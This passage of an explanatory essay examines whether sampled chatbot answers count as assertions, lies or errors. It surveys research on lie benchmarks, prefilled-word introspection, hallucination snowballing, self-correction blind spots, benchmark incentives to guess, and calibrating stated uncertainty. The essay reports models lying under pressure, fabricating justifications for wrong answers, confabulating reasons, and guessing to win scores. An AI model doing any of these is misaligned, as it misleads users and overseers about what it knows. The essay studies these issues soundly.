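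The speaker might also be a character. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026), Keeling and Street argue that characters in chatbot conversations can have minds. Like Smolin and Wilder, they start from interpretationism. They reject the suggestions that the user is just pretending and that a model with a mind is simulating a character without one. On their view, a character who consistently talks as if sotorasib targets G12D could count as believing it.

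Beckmann and Butlin take personas seriously as candidates because researchers have found directions in models' activations that correspond to stable dispositions. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can bring out an "evil" persona in unrelated conversations. But the helpful assistant that says G12C to one user probably has the same persona as the one that says G12D to another, since personas concern character, not details about cancer drugs. If one persona speaks in every conversation, it has still contradicted itself.

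| Candidate speaker | What it does when the reply is G12D | What if another user gets G12C? |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | Returns probabilities and asserts nothing | No conflict |
| Model and decoder together | Asserts G12D | The speaker contradicts itself |
| One conversation | Asserts G12D | Two speakers disagree |
| A persona shared by all conversations | Asserts G12D | The speaker contradicts itself |

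The single conversation seems the best candidate for the asserter, because it contains both the sentence and anything said later to defend or withdraw it. This makes commitment theories of assertion easier to apply, since whatever took on the commitment can also honour it. Researchers have studied whether it does by writing improbable answers into models' replies.

### A lie, an error or neither?

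Lying normally involves saying something one believes to be false, usually to deceive someone. Richard Ren, Arunim Agarwal and colleagues (2025) developed *The MASK Benchmark* to test whether models lie, separately from whether they are accurate. The test puts a model in a situation that gives it a reason to say something false, and records its statement. It also asks about the same fact in neutral settings to establish what the model believes. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the test treats the model as having no belief, so its statement can't count as a lie.

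This is a sensible rule for sampled answers, but it doesn't catch every unlucky draw. Suppose someone applied such a test to the invented sotorasib model, with three neutral questions at temperature 1. The chance that all three answers agree is $0.7^3 + 0.2^3 + 0.1^3$, or about 0.35, so about 65% of the time the model would count as having no belief. In about 34% of cases, all three answers would be G12C, and G12C would count as its belief. Even if the pressure had no effect, 30% of the statements would still differ from G12C. About one test in ten would therefore count an unlucky draw as a lie about G12C. Asking the pressured question several times would help, because a model that lies under pressure should do so repeatedly, while an unlucky draw usually shouldn't recur.

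A minority answer that results only from random sampling is not a lie. Even if the model has a belief that contradicts its reply, that belief played no part in choosing a false answer, and nothing in the process aimed to deceive.

The sampled answer is an error if its words have any meaning, because sotorasib doesn't target G12D. But people's honest mistakes usually come from false beliefs, and the model that gave this answer may have no false belief about the drug. The model trained on bad sources is much more like a person who is honestly mistaken.

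Some people in the tech industry have called models "bullshitters" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speakers who don't care whether what they say is true. Almotahari thinks even this may be too generous, because human bullshitters understand why truth matters but ignore it. The label fits the decoder better than the network. The network's probabilities often carry information about which answer is true, as Nakkiran and colleagues' results for base models suggest, but the decoder uses them only as the odds for a random draw.

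## Does the model treat an improbable output as its own?

The model continues from whatever token the decoder draws, likely or not. When the sotorasib model's decoder picks D, the network receives the same token it would have received if D had been the most likely choice, or if a researcher had typed it in. Experiments with typed-in words show that some models can still detect when a word doesn't fit what they were about to produce. Researchers don't appear to have published a direct test of how models treat improbable answers they have sampled, so the evidence comes from related cases.

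The network can still use the stored vectors that gave D its probability of 0.20, so it could detect that D was unlikely. But it couldn't detect whether random sampling or a person supplied the D, because the same weights processing the same text produce the same vectors either way.

### A word put in the model's mouth

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether nine of Anthropic's Claude models treat an improbable output as their own. Each model read a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and was told to immediately name the word it thought of. Lindsey wrote a random word, such as "bread", into the reply in place of the model's own answer, a technique called prefilling. He then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

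He used 50 random pairs of sentence and word and measured the "apology rate", the share of cases in which the model called the word accidental or unintended. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the replies. A reply that claimed the word and then backed away didn't count as an apology.

Lindsey tested three conditions. In the control, he changed nothing else, and the models typically disowned the word. In the second, he added a pattern representing the concept of bread to the model's activations while it read the sentence, before the word appeared. He had obtained this pattern by recording the activations of a model about to talk about bread and subtracting the average over 100 other words. Claude Opus 4.1 then said more often that it had intended to say "bread". In the third condition, he added the pattern for an unrelated word, to check that the interference alone didn't cause the change.

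When Opus 4.1 claimed an inserted word as its own, it made up a reason why the word had come to mind. One reason it gave for "bread" was so strained that it backed away from its claim.

Injecting the pattern after the inserted word, while the model read the follow-up question, had no similar effect. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the original effect most strongly, and many of the other models showed it more weakly. Lindsey compared the models at the layer and injection strength that worked best for each, so the comparison shows how large the effect can get rather than its typical size.

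The visible text was the same in all three conditions, so the model's answer must have depended partly on what it had computed before the word appeared. Lindsey says a model could judge whether a word was its own by recomputing what it would have said or by checking a stored prediction, which he calls its "intention". He thinks the results support stored predictions, at least in Opus 4 and 4.1. This is plausible but not certain, because the injection changed how the model represented the sentence, and recomputing from the altered representation would also favour "bread". Lindsey accepts that there are possibilities between these two mechanisms.

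The experiment provides less evidence about minority answers, because they are much less surprising than a random word. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability. A random word after an unrelated sentence might have a probability of one in 100,000 (an invented figure), which is a surprise of 11.5 nats. A minority answer with a probability of 0.20 has a surprise of only 1.6 nats. A model that doesn't treat the random word as its own may well treat the minority answer that way.

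The question also doesn't really test authorship, because "intended" in this experiment means something close to "expected". The sotorasib model would probably claim to have meant G12C even if a researcher had typed it into the reply, since it expected that answer. If the model sampled G12D itself and then called it an accident, it would be disowning its own output.

### Do later studies support the result?

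Two papers from March 2026 followed up a different part of Lindsey's study, in which he told models that he might inject a "thought" and asked if they detected one. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this on two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Both models often detected an injection and never reported one when there was none, but they were poor at naming the concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models notice something unusual but can't reliably tell what it is, so they make up an answer.

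That fits the invented reasons for "bread". But in some of their controls, at many layers, an injection made the models about as likely to say that *another* model had received an injected thought as to say that they had, which suggests a bias towards "yes" rather than self-knowledge. They found the effect robust only at certain layers.

The researchers also replaced a model's "Ok" with a concept word such as "Bread". When they did this without an injection, neither model reported an injected thought. So an odd word in its own reply wasn't enough to make a model report that something was wrong inside it, although they hadn't asked whether it meant the word.

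*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B and other open models detect injected thoughts. Base models lacked this ability. In the one model family with public checkpoints from each stage of training, it appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse replies. Detecting an injection and naming the injected concept relied on largely separate mechanisms. These results make it less likely that Lindsey's findings are a quirk of Claude, but they support the prefilled-word result only indirectly. Lindsey found that detecting injected thoughts and recognizing prefilled words were sensitive to injections at different layers, so the two abilities probably work differently.

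The prefilled-word result seems to vary between models. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, asked ten open models Lindsey's question and found that they still claimed about a quarter of the replies that an inserted opening had redirected. They also found that some Qwen models claimed harmless, unrelated insertions as readily as their own text.

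### Insertions that sound plausible

A sampled minority answer, unlike "bread", is usually a sensible reply to the question. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to this case in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They wrote 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept those on which a model made the same choice in all seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other choice, observed what the model did next, and asked it whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else.

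Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where the text was inserted, and never flagged its own text. It flagged 95% in one setting with the strongest prompting, so the lower figures aren't the limit of what it can recognise.

Whether a model flagged the inserted text did not fully determine whether it followed it. In one version, Wang and colleagues invented a whole earlier reply and then had the user ask for one final answer. In 28% of these cases, Opus 4.5 went back to its usual choice but still said that the earlier reply was its own. When they inserted the opening of the current reply instead, the opposite mismatch was more common, and in 28% of cases Opus 4.5 flagged the text as foreign but continued with it.

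Wang and colleagues found that a mismatch in style mainly affected whether a model flagged the text, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether it reverted. A minority answer is written in the model's own style, so if the pattern carries over, a model that had drawn G12D would identify the answer as its own but might still switch to G12C a turn later without mentioning the change.

This is still some distance from a probability of 0.20. A model that splits 80 to 20 on a question would choose the leading option all seven times only about 21% of the time ($0.8^7$), so the filter removed most such questions. Preferences also have no right answer, and a model might defend a factual claim differently.

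### Surprise and self-report

The nearest thing to a test of real sampled tokens is an experiment by G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*. They gave Llama 3.1 70B a fixed text, added one token from the model's own distribution, and measured the entropy of its next prediction. They repeated this with tokens at 20 ranks, from the most probable to unlikely but plausible ones. If $H$ is the entropy before the token, $H'$ the entropy after it and $S$ the token's surprise, the results roughly followed a straight line:

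$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a \cdot \frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

The positive slope $a$ means that a more surprising token leaves the model less certain about what comes next. For the sotorasib model, $H$ is 0.80, and the surprise is 0.36 for C and 1.61 for D, so the fraction on the right is about −0.56 after C and +1.0 after D. The constant $\beta$ was strongly negative in chats, so entropy could fall after either letter, but it would still be higher after D than after C.

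A researcher doesn't have to wait for the decoder to sample an improbable token, since adding one from the distribution has the same effect. However, the experiment used open-ended prompts and the first token of the reply, so the result may not hold for factual answers.

G. and Lindsey also found an internal representation of surprise, and pushing the activations towards higher surprise raised the entropy. So an improbable token measurably affects what the model does next. This doesn't mean the model disowns the token, since it could become less certain after writing D and still say, if asked, that it had meant to write it.

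In a separate test, the researchers told the same model to answer a question and then report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. When the question was "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and the inserted opening was "Haggis is", the model usually reported the prefill. The researchers then replaced its stored vectors for the question with those for a question specifically about haggis. After this swap, the model almost never reported a prefill, even when they made the swap after the answer was finished. The model therefore seems to decide whether there was a prefill when it has to report, by comparing the answer with what its stored vectors for the question lead it to expect.

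The surprise signal had no detectable effect on that verdict. Changing only the part of the activations that represents surprise and entropy left the verdict the same, while changing everything else flipped it. Lindsey's question may therefore involve a different mechanism from the one by which an unlucky draw affects later words.

### What models do after a mistake

Chatbots usually continue from what they have said without being asked if they meant it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, showed that two early chatbots, ChatGPT and GPT-4, tended to justify their mistakes. They asked the models yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections, with 500 questions on each topic. The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then gave reasons. GPT-4 wrongly said that 9677 is not prime and supported this by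 claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677. When asked separately, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

Zhang and colleagues use the term "snowballing" for cases where a model's first word commits it to an answer and it then makes further false claims to stay consistent. In a few cases, GPT-4 acknowledged its mistake and revised the answer. In new conversations, ChatGPT identified 67% of its false justifications as false, and GPT-4 identified 87%.

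The main runs used greedy decoding, so the wrong "Yes" or "No" was the model's most probable first word, not an unlucky draw. Temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9 gave similar error rates, but Zhang and colleagues didn't separate the most probable answers from the less probable ones. The mechanism should still apply to a less probable answer.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) is a newer test of whether models correct errors in their own replies that they would correct in a user's message. It places the same error, such as "The answer is 3" after "What is the answer of 1 + 1?", in either the user's message or the model's reply. The "blind spot" is the proportion by which the model's success falls when the error is in its own reply. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason before answering. With that blind spot, a model that corrected 80% of errors in a user's message would correct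 only about 28% of the same errors in its own reply. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

An improbable statement in a model's reply doesn't reliably prompt a correction. Almost any model would find "3" a very unlikely answer, yet many left it uncorrected when nobody questioned it. The models Lindsey tested disowned an odd word when asked about it, so whether a model builds on a sentence or disowns it may depend on the setting.

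Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Typical instruction-tuning examples contain no words such as "Wait" or "However", while data generated by reasoning models contains many of them. Reasoning models may therefore catch an error introduced by sampling while they reason, though Tsui's main results don't cover such models.

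Tsui also tested errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When the same errors were presented as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This fits the trivia results of Simhi and colleagues, in which models rarely had a right answer to sample after giving a wrong one. Tsui's injection tests ran at temperature 0, so neither the planted errors nor the continuations were improbable outputs chosen by random sampling.

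Asking a model to check its work may not help much. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports that earlier research found self-correction within one conversation to be unreliable, sometimes turning right answers into wrong ones. If a model withdraws G12D when a user questions it, this shows little unless the model would have kept G12C if questioned in the same way.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would start with factual questions that a model answers differently across samples. A researcher could sample 200 answers to each question at temperature 1 and group them by meaning. For the sotorasib model, this should give about 140 replies of G12C, 40 of G12D and 20 of G12V. The researcher would then continue some of these conversations with Lindsey's question, some with a neutral request to explain the answer, and some with a mild challenge.

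The test needs the replies that gave the leading answer as a control, because the question "Was it an accident?" suggests that something went wrong, and a model might apologise for any answer. Only a difference between the apology rates for leading and minority answers would show that the model treats its minority answers differently. The test should also include questions on which the minority answer is true. Otherwise, it could not distinguish a model that disowns an answer because it is improbable from one that disowns it because it recognises that the answer is false.

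Repeating the test with answers at probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.05 and below would show how improbable an answer must be before models disown it. If they disown only answers far below 0.05, they treat nearly everything they sample as their own, and a theory that defines assertion by commitment could count G12D as the conversation's assertion. If the apology rate rises steadily as the probability falls, models have some access to how probable their answers are and could be trained to mention it unprompted.

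With a reasoning model, the researcher would also have to record the reasoning, since a model that had already chosen G12D there would have little reason to call it an accident.

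## Why is an uncertain answer worded with confidence?

A language model can put almost all its probability on answering with a flat statement, such as "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D", while its probability for which mutation to name is spread over several answers. Random sampling then changes the mutation from one user to the next but not the confident wording.

Suppose that the invented sotorasib model opens with "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12" 98% of the time and with "I think sotorasib targets KRAS G12" the other 2%. The final letter then follows with the usual probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. On average, a thousand replies would look like this:

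| Opening | G12C | G12D | G12V | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 686 | 196 | 98 | 980 |
| "I think" | 14 | 4 | 2 | 20 |

The entropy is 0.10 nats over the two openings and 0.80 nats over the three letters. Of the 200 users who get G12D, 196 get it in a sentence with no hedge.

The decoder also picks the opening before the answer letter, so to begin with "I think", the model must already have information that the letter is uncertain. This is plausible, since Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation of calibration in base models assumes that the models have such information before the first word. The model could also add "though I'm not certain" after the letter, but by then a full stop is nearly certain to come next.

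Hedging at random would not solve the problem. If the model hedged in 30% of its replies, regardless of which letter it gave, 14% of users would still read G12D stated without a hedge. A model that expressed its uncertainty well would hedge every time someone asked about sotorasib and never when someone asked for the capital of France.

### Where the flat sentence comes from

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, say that base models rarely express doubt because they learn from authoritative internet text. In the earlier invented example, 70% of the relevant texts give C and 30% give D. Each writer may have been sure and so not written "probably", in which case the only sign of doubt is that the texts disagree. A model that imitates these texts well will state C in some runs and D in others, without hedging in either case.

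Models also learn forms much more easily than rare facts. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of a research paper with the same title, points out that large models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows consistent patterns, while no pattern predicts something like a pet's birthday. In the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on the errors of a calibrated base model, even one trained on error-free text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will still word those answers correctly, because it has seen a great many sentences that announce a birthday.

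Post-training probably strengthens a model's tendency to word uncertain answers with confidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes this partly to human raters, who often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Developers use the raters' choices to train a reward model, a network that scores replies, and then train the language model to earn high scores. Because reinforcement learning favours the highest-scoring replies, even a slight preference for unhedged ones could make phrases like "I think" very rare.

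Users and developers sometimes ask for unqualified answers without meaning to. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, found that prompts asking for brevity made replies up to ten times shorter with little loss of accuracy. But the short replies often left out phrases such as "the FIFA world cup was in", which would have shown how the model interpreted the question. The user's mood may matter too. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a study in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious.

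### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. They told it to answer only if it knew, in the form DD-MM. On three attempts it gave 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. The format left no room to hedge, but the model could have declined to give a date.

Kalai and colleagues explain this by comparing models to students taking an exam. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a probability $p$ of being right therefore earns $p$ points on average, so even guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave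 partial credit, but its rubric appeared to allow a fair answer containing a falsehood to score higher than "I don't know".

They propose that each test should state a confidence threshold $t$ in its instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A guess then has a positive expected score only if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. The table applies the rule to two guesses, on the assumption that the sotorasib model's leading answer really has a 70% chance of being right.

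| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score, G12C at 0.70 | Expected score, random birthday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | −0.99 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.20 | −2.99 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.00 | −8.97 |

(Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) To get the best score, a model should name G12C at the first two thresholds and say "I don't know" at the other two.

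OpenAI shows the effect of the usual scoring with two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last row below adds the one-point penalty that goes with a threshold of 0.5.

| Result on SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Points per 100 questions, usual scoring | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions, one point off for each wrong answer | −4 | −51 |

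Ranked by accuracy alone, o4-mini comes out slightly ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

The scoring argument is convincing, but it rests on an analysis of incentives rather than a comparison of models trained under different scoring rules. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations don't cause hallucinations directly. Evaluations matter because developers want their models to do well on them.

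The argument also explains why a model answers at all better than it explains why the model answers without hedging. A grader with G12C on the answer sheet would probably accept "It's probably G12C", so the hedge wouldn't affect the score. Exact-match grading discourages vagueness, since "sometime in autumn" doesn't match a date. But Kalai and colleagues say their paper concerns the choice of what to say and leaves aside the finer points of wording. One has to go back to the training text and the raters to explain the missing "probably".

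"I don't know" isn't always the best reply when a model is uncertain, either. If the sotorasib model declined whenever its confidence fell below 0.75, it would withhold an answer that is right seven times in ten. In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To cut its error rate to 5% by abstaining, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. They therefore prefer models to answer and hedge, and they count only confident errors as hallucinations.

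### Indifference or misreporting?

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, blames the reward used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. This method trains a model on the preferences of human raters, and it rewards replies for seeming helpful, fluent and polite. DeVilling says that "truth carries no gradient" in this process, meaning that nothing in it pushes the model towards the truth. The result is bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, which requires no intention to deceive. In one example, a chatbot without access to a clock told a user that it was 3:47 pm in Tokyo. Only when the user objected did it admit that it couldn't know the time.

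DeVilling also separates calibration from wording. A model might be 60% confident that Thomas Newcomen invented the first practical steam engine in 1712 and still state it as fact. It might answer 50 trivia questions with 70% confidence, get 35 right and word all 50 answers identically. Its confidence scores would be perfectly calibrated, but users would never see them. DeVilling proposes having raters reward replies that express the model's uncertainty.

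These examples seem hard to reconcile with the charge that the model is indifferent to truth. DeVilling writes that a calibrated model "knows, in a functional sense, that it doesn't know". If so, an unhedged answer conflicts with the model's own uncertainty, so it looks more like a misreport than like bullshit.

The two descriptions are compatible if the network registers its uncertainty but the reward doesn't depend on how accurately the text conveys it. A model trained this way could have a fairly good estimate of its own uncertainty that never reaches the text. One can test this by adding a reward for accurate wording. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) did this with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Before the extra training, the uncertainty the model stated had almost no relation to the spread of its samples (a rank correlation of 0.03). Afterwards,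 the correlation on new questions was 0.67. A reward can't draw out information that isn't there, so the model must have had access to something that predicts the spread.

However, that something need not be a record of the model's own state. The model may have learned that questions about obscure people tend to produce scattered answers, which an outsider could also predict from the question. Yona and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that a model could learn to hedge whenever a prompt mentions something rare. The Tokyo exchange is even weaker evidence, because a model might also apologise when challenged on a true answer.

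DeVilling's claim about the missing gradient is also too strong. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which post-training with human feedback made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, and the usual benchmarks reward right answers. But the usual rewards don't account for whether an answer's wording matches how probable the answer is. Rewards also can't be the whole cause of confident wording, since base models already write unhedged sentences before any training with rewards.

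"Misreport" also needs qualifying, because the sentence "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D" makes a claim about a drug, not about the model. It misleads users about the model's confidence only because stating something flatly normally implies that the speaker believes it, as in Moore's paradox.

### How closely wording follows the samples

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, devised a way to measure the mismatch. For each claim $A_j$ in a reply, they compare its decisiveness, which is how probable a reader would think the claim from the wording alone, with the model's confidence, which is the share of 20 further samples that don't contradict it. The faithfulness of a reply with $n$ claims is

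$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl|\,\text{dec}(A_j) - \text{conf}(A_j)\,\bigr|$$

A flat "G12C" from the sotorasib model has a decisiveness of about 1 and a confidence of 0.70, so it scores 0.70. A flat "G12D" scores 0.20. If readers take "probably" to mean 75%, "It's probably G12C" scores 0.95.

They tested three versions of Google's Gemini and two of OpenAI's GPT on two sets of factual questions. Because a model that is usually confident could score high simply by never hedging, they averaged the scores evenly across ten levels of confidence. With this averaging, a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, the five models never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Telling them to hedge when uncertain helped a little, and the best score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on one set. Even in that case, decisiveness was only weakly correlated with confidence,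 so the model hedged some answers that it gave consistently and stated some answers that varied without hedging.

All these answers came from greedy decoding, which would make the sotorasib model answer G12C every time and score 0.70. With sampling at temperature 1, its unhedged replies would average 0.54 ($0.7^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2$). The published scores may therefore be higher than a chatbot that samples would get.

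Another weakness of the scale is that a score in the 0.7s doesn't by itself show that a model's wording tracks its samples. A model that worded every answer as 50% likely to be right would score about 0.75, because its decisiveness of 0.5 is on average 0.25 away from a confidence spread evenly between 0 and 1. Users couldn't tell from that model's wording which answers to doubt.

Later studies found similar results. In *MetaFaith* (2025), models without special instructions scored around 0.5 or lower, and their average decisiveness was close to 1 even when they were very uncertain. Asking them to express uncertainty raised scores by up to 0.2, but no single wording worked best for all models. Baan and colleagues tested six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, on questions that were often ambiguous. By default, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer only 3% of the time. Most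 of the models in these studies date from 2023 to 2025, so newer ones may do better. Yona and colleagues still regard faithful wording as an unsolved problem, but they reported in 2026 that reasoning models express their confidence considerably better than others, even though these models hallucinate more.

### Training a model to state its uncertainty

The right hedge depends on what the model knows, which complicates the obvious remedy of training it on examples of hedged answers. If an example pairs a question with "I'm not sure" and the model knows the answer, it learns to express doubt about things it knows. Yona and colleagues call this the bootstrapping paradox, because the examples stay fixed while the model's knowledge changes during training.

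*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) partly addresses this by training models to choose hedges that match their own confidence. One set of hedges ranged from "highly improbable" through "maybe" to "definite". After this training, OLMo2 13B scored 0.78 on the faithfulness measure with one set of hedges and 0.80 with another, so the exact words seem to matter little. Both scores are well above those from ordinary prompts, but only slightly above the 0.75 a model would get by always expressing 50% confidence. The average alone therefore can't show how well the hedges fit individual answers.

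Jenane and colleagues trained their model to give a number instead. Their method has three stages:

1. They sampled several answers to each question at temperature 1 and measured how far the answers differed in meaning. They used a relative of semantic entropy that works on the similarities between answers and needs no clusters.
2. They converted each measurement into a probability of error, using separate questions for which they knew whether the model's answer was right. This is the target, $u_{\text{cal}}$.
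3. They gave the model a question with an answer that it had already written, and had it reason about its uncertainty and then state a probability of error, $u$. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for coming close to the target.

The reward was

$$R = 1 - \max\bigl(0.05,\ |u - u_{\text{cal}}|\bigr)$$

If the target is 0.30, a model that outputs 0.28 scores 0.95 and one that outputs 0.05 scores 0.75. Once trained, the model can estimate its uncertainty from one answer, whereas semantic entropy requires ten.

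The model was trained on trivia and general-knowledge questions and also tested on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems that it hadn't seen in this training. For comparison, another copy was trained with a reward based on whether each answer was right. ECE is expected calibration error (lower is better), and an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Version of the model | ECE, trivia | AUROC, trivia | Correlation with target | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths |
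|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Before training, reasoning first | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Rewarded for predicting correctness | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for matching the spread | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

Both rewards taught the model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones about equally well, but the reward based on spread gave much better-calibrated confidence scores, especially in maths. Those scores roughly matched how often the model was right, but they were only modestly good at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.67 on the maths problems.

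This training doesn't change the original sentence. The model produces the number in a separate step, so a user who reads "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D" benefits only if the chatbot also displays the number or rewrites the reply to reflect it.

A deeper problem is that Jenane and colleagues compute one target per question, from the spread of all the samples, so G12C and G12D have the same target. They also judged correctness with answers sampled at temperature 0.1, which are nearly always the model's most probable answers. If the sotorasib model's probabilities are accurate, its most probable answer is wrong 30% of the time, and the target would be about 0.30 for both replies. The user who got G12D should have seen about 0.80. The experiment also covers only one model, with 7 billion parameters, and larger models may need less help or respond differently.

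### Showing a model its own samples

Baan and colleagues tried belief-augmented generation, which needs no training. The system first samples ten answers to the user's question without showing them to the user. It then puts them into a new prompt and instructs the model to compare them and choose how to respond. If the answers contradict each other on the facts, the model should decline to answer. If they reflect different readings of the question, it should ask which one the user meant, and if they mostly agree, it should answer directly. After a clarifying question, the system can repeat the process with the user's reply.

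They tested this on 1,832 questions from AmbigQA, with another model playing the user. One question, about the female singer on "Gimme Shelter", has two answers, Merry Clayton for the recording and Lisa Fischer for the tour, so a good reply asks which version the user means. With two rounds of sampling and the best of three prompts for each model, accuracy rose by an average of 18.5 percentage points over ordinary replies. The gain was 27 points for Qwen3-8B (33.1% to 60.2%) and about 11 for Gemini 2.5 Flash (59.1% to 69.8%).

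Part of this gain comes from leaving out the questions a model declined to answer. Suppose a model would get 40 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, but it declines 30, of which it would have got only 4 right. Its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 40% to 51% (36 of 70), although users receive four fewer right answers. Baan and colleagues found that declining was the main source of the gains for the Qwen3 models, while Gemini's came more evenly from all three kinds of reply.

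The models tended to decline questions they would have answered wrongly. Qwen3-14B's ordinary replies were right on 68.5% of the questions it chose to answer directly and 12.2% of those it declined. Both Qwen3-14B and Gemini answered directly less often as the semantic entropy of the samples rose. When the models had the same choices but not the samples, their decisions didn't follow the entropy. An instruction to take uncertainty into account therefore seems to work much better when the prompt includes evidence of the model's uncertainty.

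Models using this method still have trouble telling their own ignorance from ambiguity in the question. When samples named different actors for one role, models sometimes invented film adaptations to explain the difference and asked the user which one they meant. Only 55% to 64% of the questions for which models requested clarification were ambiguous, depending on the model, compared with about 59% of all questions.

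It can also leave the answer sounding too confident. If the model is shown its ten answers about sotorasib and seven are G12C, it may treat them as mostly agreeing and state G12C without hedging. Baan and colleagues suggest that a hedged answer could replace the refusal, but they didn't test this. Each question also requires ten extra samples and a longer prompt.

Neither the training nor the extra samples can help when a model is consistently wrong. The model that learned from bad sources would still produce G12D in seven of ten samples, so the most faithful reply it could give is "It's probably G12D". Yona and colleagues call errors that a model makes with real confidence "honest mistakes", and they think that only better knowledge can remove them.

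## Would always giving the most probable answer close the gap?

If a chatbot always gave its most probable answer, chance would no longer decide what the user reads. In the invented sotorasib example, the model would answer G12C every time, never G12D. But the answer would sound just as certain as before. Greedy decoding, the usual way to remove randomness, also sometimes misses the most probable answer.

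The case for always giving the leading answer rests on accuracy. Suppose the probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 are calibrated. Over many questions with this split, a model that always gives the leading answer is then right 70% of the time. A model that samples at temperature 1 is right only 54% of the time:

$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54$$

With calibrated probabilities, sampling never does better than the leading answer, and it does equally well only if every possible answer is equally probable.

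Greedy decoding easily finds the most probable answer when the whole answer is one token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) proves that greedy decoding is optimal in a case like this and tests it on MMLU. The small model Qwen2.5-VL 3B got 73.2% right with greedy decoding and between 68.8% and 71.8% with two kinds of truncated sampling.

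Always giving the most probable answer has no advantage if that answer is usually wrong, because no decoder can remove errors that a model makes consistently. The model trained on bad sources, which assigns the wrong answer G12D a probability of 0.70, answers correctly for one user in five when it samples and for none when it always gives its most probable answer.

### Why greedy decoding can miss the leading answer

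Suppose someone asks a language model who wrote a certain report. The first token is "John" with probability 0.55 or "Mary" with probability 0.45. After "John", two surnames are equally likely, and after "Mary", the model always continues with "Smith".

| Full name | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mary Smith | 0.45 × 1 | 0.45 |
| John Brown | 0.55 × 0.5 | 0.275 |
| John Clark | 0.55 × 0.5 | 0.275 |

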